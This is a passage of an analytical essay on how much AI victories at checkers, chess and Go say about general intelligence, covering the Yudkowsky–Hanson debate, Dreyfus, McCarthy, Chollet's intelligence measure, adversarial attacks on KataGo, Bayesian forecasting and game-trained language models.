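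Hanson answered that the dispute was about breadth. He had agreed that AI might make the economy grow faster, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. Computer science had produced simple, superhuman tools for decades, such as sorting programs and the statistical method of linear regression. He thought AlphaGo Zero was another such tool and deserved praise, but that most practical problems require complicated combinations of tools. He did not see how finding one more tool could be much evidence either way.

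Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo Zero should have been to someone with Hanson's views. If it was three times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, a reader who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a 75 percent chance. If it was equally likely on both, the reader should stay at 50 percent. Hanson came close to treating it as equally likely on both, which seems too dismissive. He had stressed domain knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero showed that centuries of it were unnecessary in a hard domain. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would also see large, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance as a reason to change his view of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero was arguably such an innovation, though only at Go.

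Yudkowsky's point about speed is weaker evidence that AlphaGo's progress surprised people in general. He admitted losing money betting against its rate of progress, but the day before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open gave the program a 65 percent chance of winning.

Later arguments about AI progress also cited games. In a late 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a relative of AlphaZero that reportedly learned Atari video games from very little play. He thought the result, if true, refuted Christiano's view of how progress happens in the most general current AI systems. A few weeks earlier, he had counted a different result as "an iota of evidence" in Christiano's favor.

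Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long. General-purpose models are stronger evidence against this estimate than AlphaGo Zero was, because they write software, prove theorems and answer everyday questions. Their success also counts against Hanson's claim that simple general tools would not be enough, though developers still combine these models with much other software.

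Chinook fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's because it depended on a large stock of human knowledge and improved gradually. The fit is incomplete, since a small university team did most of the work, without a market of suppliers. Someone judging only from checkers in 1994 could reasonably have concluded that champion play requires a great deal of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero showed that this was not true of board games in general.

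Checkers also came up in an objection to Yudkowsky's earlier enthusiasm for AlphaGo. In the forum thread *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning*, a commenter complained that his argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people could have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. They would have been wrong, because the same programs could not play Go. The objection is a fair warning against reading too much into one victory, and Chinook illustrates it well. It applies less to AlphaZero, whose designers used the same learning method to master three games, something Chinook's designers never tried.

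## The case that game victories show little

In the late 1950s, chess programs could barely beat a beginner. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1957, Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, and the computer that beat Garry Kasparov could only play chess.

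People who discount game victories think a machine might win at any game without most of the abilities a person would need, so a win proves only that the machine can win that game.

### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected before Simon's ten years were up. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared what AI researchers had promised with what they had delivered, and found that early success usually led to a standstill. For example, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, but ten years and about $16 million of US government money later, they still could not produce good automatic translations. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote, machines could play on a full-sized board, but they played poorly, and the larger board seemed to be the only improvement.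 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus also examined the geometry proof that had impressed I. J. Good, in which a program compared a triangle with its own mirror image. One reviewer had written that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. He was less careful about checkers, and repeated the story that Arthur Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

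Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors who had asked Samuel for his program's best game, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In his best-known objection, Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He later called the mistake the "first step fallacy", a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

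A man who climbs a tree to reach the moon does get a few meters closer, but he is wrong to expect that more climbing will get him there. Early success at part of a problem is good evidence about the whole only if the same method will work on the rest. Anyone who argues that game victories show little therefore has to explain why the methods that win games won't work on the rest of the problem.

Dreyfus thought that chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board and then "count out", working through moves and replies as a program does. One player whose thoughts Simon had recorded began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought this was far too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece in turn.

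Checkers needs much less zeroing in than chess does. Dreyfus pointed out that checkers has only two kinds of move, that captures are compulsory and that pieces block each other, so a program could look as many as 20 moves ahead. He therefore put checkers in the same class as tic-tac-toe. He put chess and Go in a harder class, where the number of possibilities grows so fast that a difference in degree becomes, in practice, a difference in kind. He expected digital computers to make little progress on games in that class.

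Dreyfus was right about checkers, which the Alberta team solved by counting out on an enormous scale, but wrong about chess and Go. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by counting out. The Go programs do something like zeroing in, because their neural networks pick out a few promising moves before the search begins. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's guess that recognizing patterns might take a new type of computer, whose individual components would not perform simple, easily described functions. A neural network fits that description fairly well, but it runs on an ordinary digital computer.

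This failure does not refute the general objection, but it is a reason for caution about pessimistic forecasts too. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, observed in his preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it might be normal for very hard problems. A standstill alone does not show which explanation is right. Oettinger also complained that AI researchers had responded to Dreyfus's earlier criticism by shouting. One reply, Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), had the subtitle "A Budget of Fallacies".

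### McCarthy and the racing fruit flies

John McCarthy was committed to AI and had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, but he thought computer chess had gone wrong. A month after Deep Blue's victory, he complained in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) that most researchers in the area had focused on winning tournaments, to the detriment of science.

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

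He named three abilities that people use in chess and that the programs lacked:

- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes threw out good moves. Around 1969 programmers found that they got better results by having the computer examine every move, which is possible in chess because a position offers only about 40.
- People who have seen that a move is bad in one position reject similar moves in similar positions. An early Soviet program did this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
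- People divide the board into areas and think about each one before combining them. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while the programs of the time could not search it deeply.

McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that a programmer could win only with better ideas. He had already called for more scientific contests in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989). He also thought money was part of the problem. A manager at the US defense research agency once agreed that a student's chess program was worthwhile, but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support.

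Only some of the work on the checkers program Chinook advanced AI research. The Alberta team learned about search from it, but their work on its opening book helped the program win and taught researchers little else.

McCarthy was too sure about which ideas would matter. He wrote that Go programs were weak because dividing the board is "absolutely necessary" in Go and nobody knew how to make computers do it well. AlphaGo's designers never wrote a method for dividing the board. Its networks may have learned something similar, but researchers did not have to understand it first. With enough training, a program can win at a game that its makers understand no better than before, which weakens McCarthy's claim that winning became separated from understanding by accident, because contests were badly designed.

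### Skill that developers can buy

McCarthy objected to programs that relied on hardware to win. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, extended the objection to knowledge and practice, and proposed a way to measure how much a program's skill depended on them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in what people know or by letting it practice without limit. Its skill then reveals little about how it would cope with anything new.

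Chollet's simplest example of skill gained from unlimited training data is a large lookup table. A developer who can generate unlimited examples of a video game stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations. The program finds the stored situation most like the current one and copies the action. With enough entries it would play superbly, but adding entries would not improve its ability to handle a situation unlike any in the table.

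He saw a real case in OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalization, the ability to handle situations not encountered before. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility does not generalize at all, because no position is new to it. One that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalization. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalization, and people, who take up entirely new kinds of task, show extreme generalization. Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the program's developers as well as to the program. If the developers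 anticipated it, they may have solved the problem themselves and built the solution into the program.

In that case, he argues, all the intelligence belongs to the developers, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

The method behind a game-playing program can be useful elsewhere even if the program itself is not. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. Google DeepMind later used AlphaZero's algorithm in AlphaProof, which proves theorems.

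### How Chollet's measure works

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the "skill program" it produces after practicing a task. A tester freezes the skill program and tries it in new situations. For a neural network, the training procedure is the learner and the trained network is the skill program. Chollet applies the word "intelligence" only to the learner.

In simplified form, a learner's score is

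intelligence = average over tasks of [V × S × D / (P + E)]

- V is the value that people place on the task.
- S is the level of skill the learner has to reach.
- D is the generalization difficulty, or how much the learner has to work out beyond what its starting knowledge and its training supply.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge that the learner starts with.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that it receives during practice.

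The full formula also covers every course of training that would bring the learner up to the required skill, weighted by its likelihood. A learner that succeeds only half the time therefore gets less credit.

Like the Legg–Hutter score, the measure relies on the lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that performs the task well enough. P is the share of it that the learner's starting state already supplies. E adds up the useful information in each step of practice, as a share of the same length, and it can exceed 1 because a slow learner needs to receive the same information several times. D is the share still missing from the learner's starting state and the shortest program that would have done best in training. (Chollet's prose describes D as the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share that they do not.)

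In a made-up example, three learners reach the same skill at a game whose shortest good program is 1,000 bits long, and V and S are both 1.

| Learner | P | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Learner with a lot of built-in knowledge | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Learner with a lot of practice | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 3 = 0.1 |

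All three would be evenly matched in play, but the quick learner scores six times as high as the others. Built-in knowledge counts against a learner in two ways, because it raises P and lowers D by leaving less to work out.

D also conflicts with Occam's razor, which Legg and Hutter built into their score. In Chollet's example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a number line is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", the rule fails, while a longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet concludes that being ready for an uncertain future takes more than the simplest summary of the past. But the example shows only that the simplest rule can fail. If the new point had been −0.2 and "false", the simple rule would have been right and the longer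 program wrong.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then gets three attempts to do the same to a new grid. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not solve them in advance.

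### Chinook's score

Chinook did not learn from its games, so in Chollet's scheme it is a skill program and has no score. The learner that produced it was the Alberta team, with its computers and a library of checkers books. If we treat Chinook as a learner anyway, it starts with everything it will ever use, so P is 1, E and D are both 0, and the score is V × S × 0 / 1 = 0. Better play would raise S but leave the score at zero.

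Samuel's 1959 program was a far weaker player, but it would score above zero at checkers because it learned its own weights, which helped in positions it had never seen. Its average over a wide range of tasks would still be tiny, because it could learn only checkers.

A program that plays from the 2007 solution is like the one that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility. Chollet's comparison with ink and paper fits almost literally, since the program follows a proof that the Alberta team's computers recorded.

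Checkers also exposes a flaw in the formula, which is that "shortest program" ignores how long the program takes to run. A short program that contained the rules and searched every line of play to the end would play perfect checkers, but no computer could finish the search in time to make a move. Under the formula, anyone who knows the rules therefore already has nearly the whole solution, so a gifted child who learned checkers in a week would score close to zero, as Chinook would. Chollet says that researchers could add computing time to the measure but leaves it out, although the measure needs it for games with simple rules.

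Some people also doubt the idea behind the formula. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word comes down to it. A machine that left the factory already better than people at every science, trade and art would get a very low score on Chollet's formula because it had so little left to learn, yet it would meet Bostrom's definition, which depends only on performance. Chollet's measure is therefore a poor test of superintelligence, but it is much better at showing whether a victory in one game should raise expectations about other tasks.

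### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments with Go suggest that a winning program may not have mastered even the game it plays, although critics of game victories usually grant that it has. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker similarly, but against frozen copies of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker could feed positions to KataGo's network and see its output, but not its inner workings. When the attacker searched ahead, it used this network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

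The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Because these wins were close to a technicality, the team barred KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

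The researchers trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The strategy also worked against the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to surpass the best human players.

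| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching ten million steps for a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical defense.

The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

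KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with such rings, and the old attacker gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps, using a slightly different version of the trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, after a year of this extra practice, lost 91 percent of its games at 512 steps to a new attacker. That attacker needed no ring and repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones, though the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

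A win rate is an average over the opponents a program happens to face. If one opponent in 1,000 knew a trick that always worked, a program that beat everyone else would still win 99.9 percent of its games, and nothing in its record would look wrong. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had found the weakness. The experiments show that a program can beat every human who plays normally and still misjudge positions that a human would read correctly.

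These losses do not show that KataGo was weak. Finding the ring trick took thousands of days of processor time, and nobody has searched nearly as hard for a human champion's blind spots. But a human champion who lost this way once would watch for the trick in the next game, while KataGo, which did not learn between games, lost to it in all 1,000.

The checkers program Chinook had blind spots, such as its trouble with "loose" checkers. The 2007 solution of checkers has none, and nobody has proved that of any Go program. But the solution has no blind spots because it leaves nothing unexpected for the program to deal with, so it is not evidence that the program could deal with the unexpected elsewhere.

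### The AI effect

Defenders of AI have a standard answer to all these critics, known as the "AI effect", which is that people stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, whose first example is checkers. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do such a thing, a chorus of critics said, "that's not thinking".

After Deep Blue's victory, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) described a rush to assure the public that the machine was not really intelligent. Only a year earlier, McDermott had told his AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. IBM's web pages about the matches even claimed that Deep Blue did not use AI. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) called this claim inaccurate, typical of a widespread habit and harmful to the field.

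Chollet replies that skill is evidence of different things in people and in machines. Marion Tinsley had to learn checkers with the same general abilities that people use to learn mathematics or a language, so his skill was good evidence that he had them. Chinook became a champion in a different way, so its skill was not good evidence that it had those abilities.

Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim about chess rested on that inference. As late as 1973, Newell listed what chess requires of people: search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. If a machine had needed all of these to play well, a chess champion would have been close to a general intelligence. But Deep Blue played better than anybody while lacking most of them, so people who valued chess as a sign of general ability were right to value it less after 1997.

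Knowing how Deep Blue works is no reason to call it unintelligent. If neuroscientists explained exactly how Tinsley chose his moves, nobody would think less of his mind. Deep Blue's failure at other tasks does count against it, and anybody can check that. IBM's claim plainly moved the goalposts, because researchers had treated chess programs as AI for 40 years and the only change was that one of them had won.

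Anyone who downgrades chess because a machine has mastered it should also revise the beliefs that made it seem hard. Dreyfus had argued that digital computers could do little in chess beyond helping with the calculations. His followers could not call chess easy after 1997 without giving up part of the theory that had led him to call it hard. Those who had agreed with Newell, Shaw and Simon had to admit that they had misjudged what chess requires, and should have become less sure of their judgment about the next task. Anyone who now feels certain that some task needs general intelligence, or that machines will not manage it soon, is relying on the kind of intuition that failed for chess.

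Critics can protect themselves against the charge by saying in advance what would change their minds. Chollet did this when he wrote that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a wide range of new skills, and he published ARC as a test of that kind. ARC might also have an unforeseen shortcut, a risk he tried to reduce by making most of the puzzles by hand. If a program passed, he could fairly dismiss the result by showing that the program failed at new puzzles of the same sort, but not merely because a machine had passed.

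## What general-purpose models add, and how much a game victory should count

People who take game victories seriously and people who discount them agree on most of the facts, including that Chinook became checkers champion and could do nothing else. They disagree about whether the winning method was general, whether skill at a game carries over to other work, and whether a machine has to be general to be dangerous.

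For decades, the champion programs under debate could only play games. A single general-purpose model can now play checkers, prove theorems and write software, so researchers can train one on games and then measure whether its mathematics improves.

### How far a victory should move a forecast

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability in response to evidence. Take the claim that current AI research will produce a superintelligence within 30 years, and suppose that somebody gives it a 10 percent chance. That person then hears of some achievement in AI. The new probability depends on how likely the achievement was if the claim is true (a) and how likely it was if the claim is false (b):

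new probability = (0.1 × a) / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × b)

The numbers in the table are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and each row starts again from 10 percent.

| Achievement | a | b | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-built program becomes champion at one game | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) | About 11% |
| One algorithm learns several games | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36) | About 18% |
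| One model reaches expert level in many fields it was not built for | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) | 40% |

Chinook is a champion checkers program built by hand. A small team with good computers and expert advice could have built it whether or not superintelligence was on the way, so a and b are almost equal and the forecast hardly changes. AlphaZero is the obvious example of one algorithm that learned several games. On these numbers, that result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds double. For the broad model, the odds rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9.

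Someone who has seen all three achievements cannot simply multiply their effects, because a field whose learning methods work on several games is already more likely to produce a broad model. The arrival of such a model is therefore less surprising than it looks.

People disagree mostly about b. Those who discount games think someone would have developed an algorithm like AlphaZero's anyway, because board games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice. If they raise b for that row from 0.4 to 0.7, the result falls back to 11 percent. Somebody who shares Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of AlphaGo Zero might lower it to 0.2, which gives 31 percent. For the broad model, the dispute is over the words "not built for". If its developers deliberately trained it on those fields, b might be 0.3, which gives 18 percent.

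The two sides also start with different probabilities. With the same likelihoods, the broad model raises an initial estimate of 1 percent to about 6 percent, and one of 50 percent to about 86 percent. The two sides could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still make very different forecasts.

### Training language models on games

Language models have skills outside games, so researchers can test whether learning a game improves them. This test was not possible with AlphaZero's chess network, which could only play chess. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models by having them play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation game. The training included no mathematics problems. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward of +1, 0 or −1 when the game ended.

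One side often has an advantage, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe. The training procedure therefore keeps a running average of the results for each side of each game and rewards the model for doing better than that average. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a draw as −0.3. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent.

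The team then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained to predict text, with little further training.

| Extra training | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model | 39.7 |
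| Self-play at Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5 |

The imitation row is a control, showing that exposure to well-played games accounts for some of the gain but that self-play adds more. Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not improve. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, apparently because it had found weaknesses to exploit. Performance collapsed when models trained against an opponent that moved at random. That result counts against a known alternative explanation, that almost any reward can bring out abilities a model already has.

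To find out what had carried over, the team used another model, GPT-4.1, to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

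The gains were much smaller for models that started with more training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from a stronger model, went from 60.4 to 61.8, and an instruction-trained Llama model went from 23.9 to 25.9. This suggests that the raw models mostly learned from the games to work through a problem carefully and finish with an answer, which they could also have learned from ordinary training. Results from a dice game that none of the models had practiced also support this. The raw model won 0.2 percent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash and every game-trained version won at least 97 percent, but an ordinary instruction-trained model won 97.6 percent without self-play.

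*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared training on games with training on the usual material, mathematics and programming problems. It used the same method to train copies of another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. Each copy then made three attempts at the same 3,100 reasoning problems from the Reasoning Gym collection.

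| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The game-trained copy's lead over the mathematics-trained copy is real but small, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Reasoning Gym includes a games category, where the game-trained copy did best, but that copy also led in algebra, while the mathematics-trained copy led in geometry. The difference may partly reflect how varied the practice was, since a game task can supply a new episode every time and a set of 100 mathematics problems stays the same. On harder tests of competition mathematics and of repairing real software, the changes were inconclusive.

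Searching through a game's possible moves can also produce training material. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models on records that ranked possible moves by value and showed what each would lead to. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The benefit depended on the model and its settings, and one model with its thinking mode on was already close to the maximum score in mathematics.

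Some researchers doubt that winning is the right thing to reward. *STRATAGEM* (2026) argues that a win or a loss does not show whether a model used reasoning that will be useful elsewhere or tricks that work only in the game. Its method also rewards abstract reasoning, and its largest gains were in competition mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that how far reinforcement learning carries over to other subjects is still "actively debated".

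These experiments support using games for training more than they support treating a victory as evidence of general ability. None of the models became a champion, and tic-tac-toe is far easier than checkers. The models whose skills carried over to mathematics had also already been trained on a great deal of it. A game-playing program with no training in mathematics would have had no mathematical skill for the practice to improve.

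### How well general-purpose models play

General-purpose models now play checkers too. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, compared 39 of them at ten games, including 9,470 games of checkers and 8,838 of chess. They used Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how they will do against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should therefore score about 91 percent. The weakest model at each game gets a rating of 0, so ratings can be compared only within the same game.

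| Model | Checkers rank | Checkers rating | Chess rank | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1375 | 1 | 1648 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1328 | 3 | 1437 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 1319 | 8 | 1315 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 1162 | 26 | 693 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 919 | 6 | 1343 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39 | 0 | 30 | 596 |

Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 77 percent against Claude Opus 5 at checkers and more than 99 percent at chess. The models differ more at these games than their similar general abilities would suggest, though people who are good at one of the games are not always good at the other. Strong play is also expensive. Gemini 4 Carbon produced about 19,000 tokens (pieces of words) per checkers move, at a cost of about 18 cents.

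The comparison included no specialized checkers program, so it does not show how any of these models would do against Chinook.

In chess, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen's *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested each model in 32 games against eight engines and converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, a popular chess website. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, while the median human grandmaster is rated 2730. A chess leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games, so its true strength could be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450.

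That is good amateur chess, but far below the best engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) puts top engines at 3500 or more. That rating is on a different scale, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

However, language models have improved quickly. The leaderboard rates o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at 1334, about 900 points below Gemini 4 Carbon. *LLM CHESS* (2025) had rated o3 even lower, at about 758 on its own scale, with the model set to use little reasoning.

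Such ratings depend heavily on how testers set up the games. GPT-5.5 ranks ninth of 39 at chess in Plomecka and colleagues' comparison, but its leaderboard rating is only 378 at the "high" reasoning setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model, ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol on the same leaderboard. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues' *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier test of about ten models, gave each model the position and the moves so far as text, with no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it attempted four illegal moves in a row.

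A program like Chinook never attempts an illegal move, because it chooses from the legal moves. On the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, about half of its 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt.

Connecting a language model to a specialist system can make it much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to a neural network that already played chess at close to superhuman strength, then trained the combination, which they call QUEEN, to explain its moves. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, almost the level of the median grandmaster. *CHSM8* (2026) rates it at 2354 on another scale, based on 200 games. When the team removed the chess network from an early version, it lost every game. Little of QUEEN's strength therefore comes from the language model's general knowledge.

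A general-purpose model can also write a specialized program. *Do programming languages still matter* describes chess engines written by AI coding agents, the best of which reached a rating of about 2100. Two of them beat a solid human-written engine rated 1820. The agents' users stopped once progress leveled off within a reasonable budget, so stronger engines may be possible. K. Eric Drexler's collection of AI services would become general by creating specialized programs like these.

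### What the same models do outside games

Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI systems had achieved by late 2026. An OpenAI system solved a famous problem in mathematics by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI agents translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks. Other agents found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user take over a computer, and drafted repairs.

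GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because researchers have tested it both in games and outside them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to François Chollet's ARC puzzles. But it scored only 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday work on a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task.

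Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested Astra on Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores nine floors, gathers resources and fights. In a single game, it earned 51.4 percent of the maximum reward using the highest reasoning effort setting and a memory system.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Craftax | 51.4% of the maximum reward, in one game |
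| Chess | 1996 on the Lichess scale, about 730 points below the median grandmaster |
| Checkers | Second of 39 general-purpose models |

The way testers present a task can matter as much as the task itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, earned 11.4 percent of the maximum score in Craftax when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7 percent when it saw pictures, and 0.3 percent when it read the game's own text descriptions. Each figure averages only five games, but the differences are large. A person might also prefer one display, but changing it would probably not take them from some progress to almost none.

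These models are clearly broad, but it is less clear that they belong in the last row of the Bayesian table, at 40 percent. That row describes a model with expert skill in fields it was not built for, and developers deliberately train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Someone who thinks this training explains most of the success should use the higher value of b, which gives 18 percent.

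The ARC-AGI-3 score is better evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems, but by Chollet's measure it means little until we know how much knowledge and practice the model had.

Even on the skeptical reading, a broad model is twice as likely if the claim about superintelligence is true as if it is false, while a hand-built champion is only one-eighth more likely. The broad model is stronger evidence because of its range of abilities, and its chess results add very little. People who discount game victories can accept this without changing their position, because these models are mediocre at chess but have many of the abilities that the champion programs lacked.

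None of this makes GPT-6 Astra or its rivals superintelligent. In one area of mathematics, the proof about fluid flow may well meet Google DeepMind's standard of beating large teams of experts. But any team with a chess engine from 2010 would beat any of these models at chess, and an office full of competent people could probably do better at the tasks in OSWorld. Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions, and chess could be one of them. Routine computer work would be a much bigger exception, since so many jobs consist of it.

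### Stockfish and whether danger requires breadth

The forecast in the Bayesian example is about superintelligence, but a machine might be dangerous without reaching that level. Some people who worry about AI make this point with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its rating is more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached. Engine and human ratings come from different competitions, but if the two are comparable, Stockfish would score about 99 percent against the highest-rated human in history.

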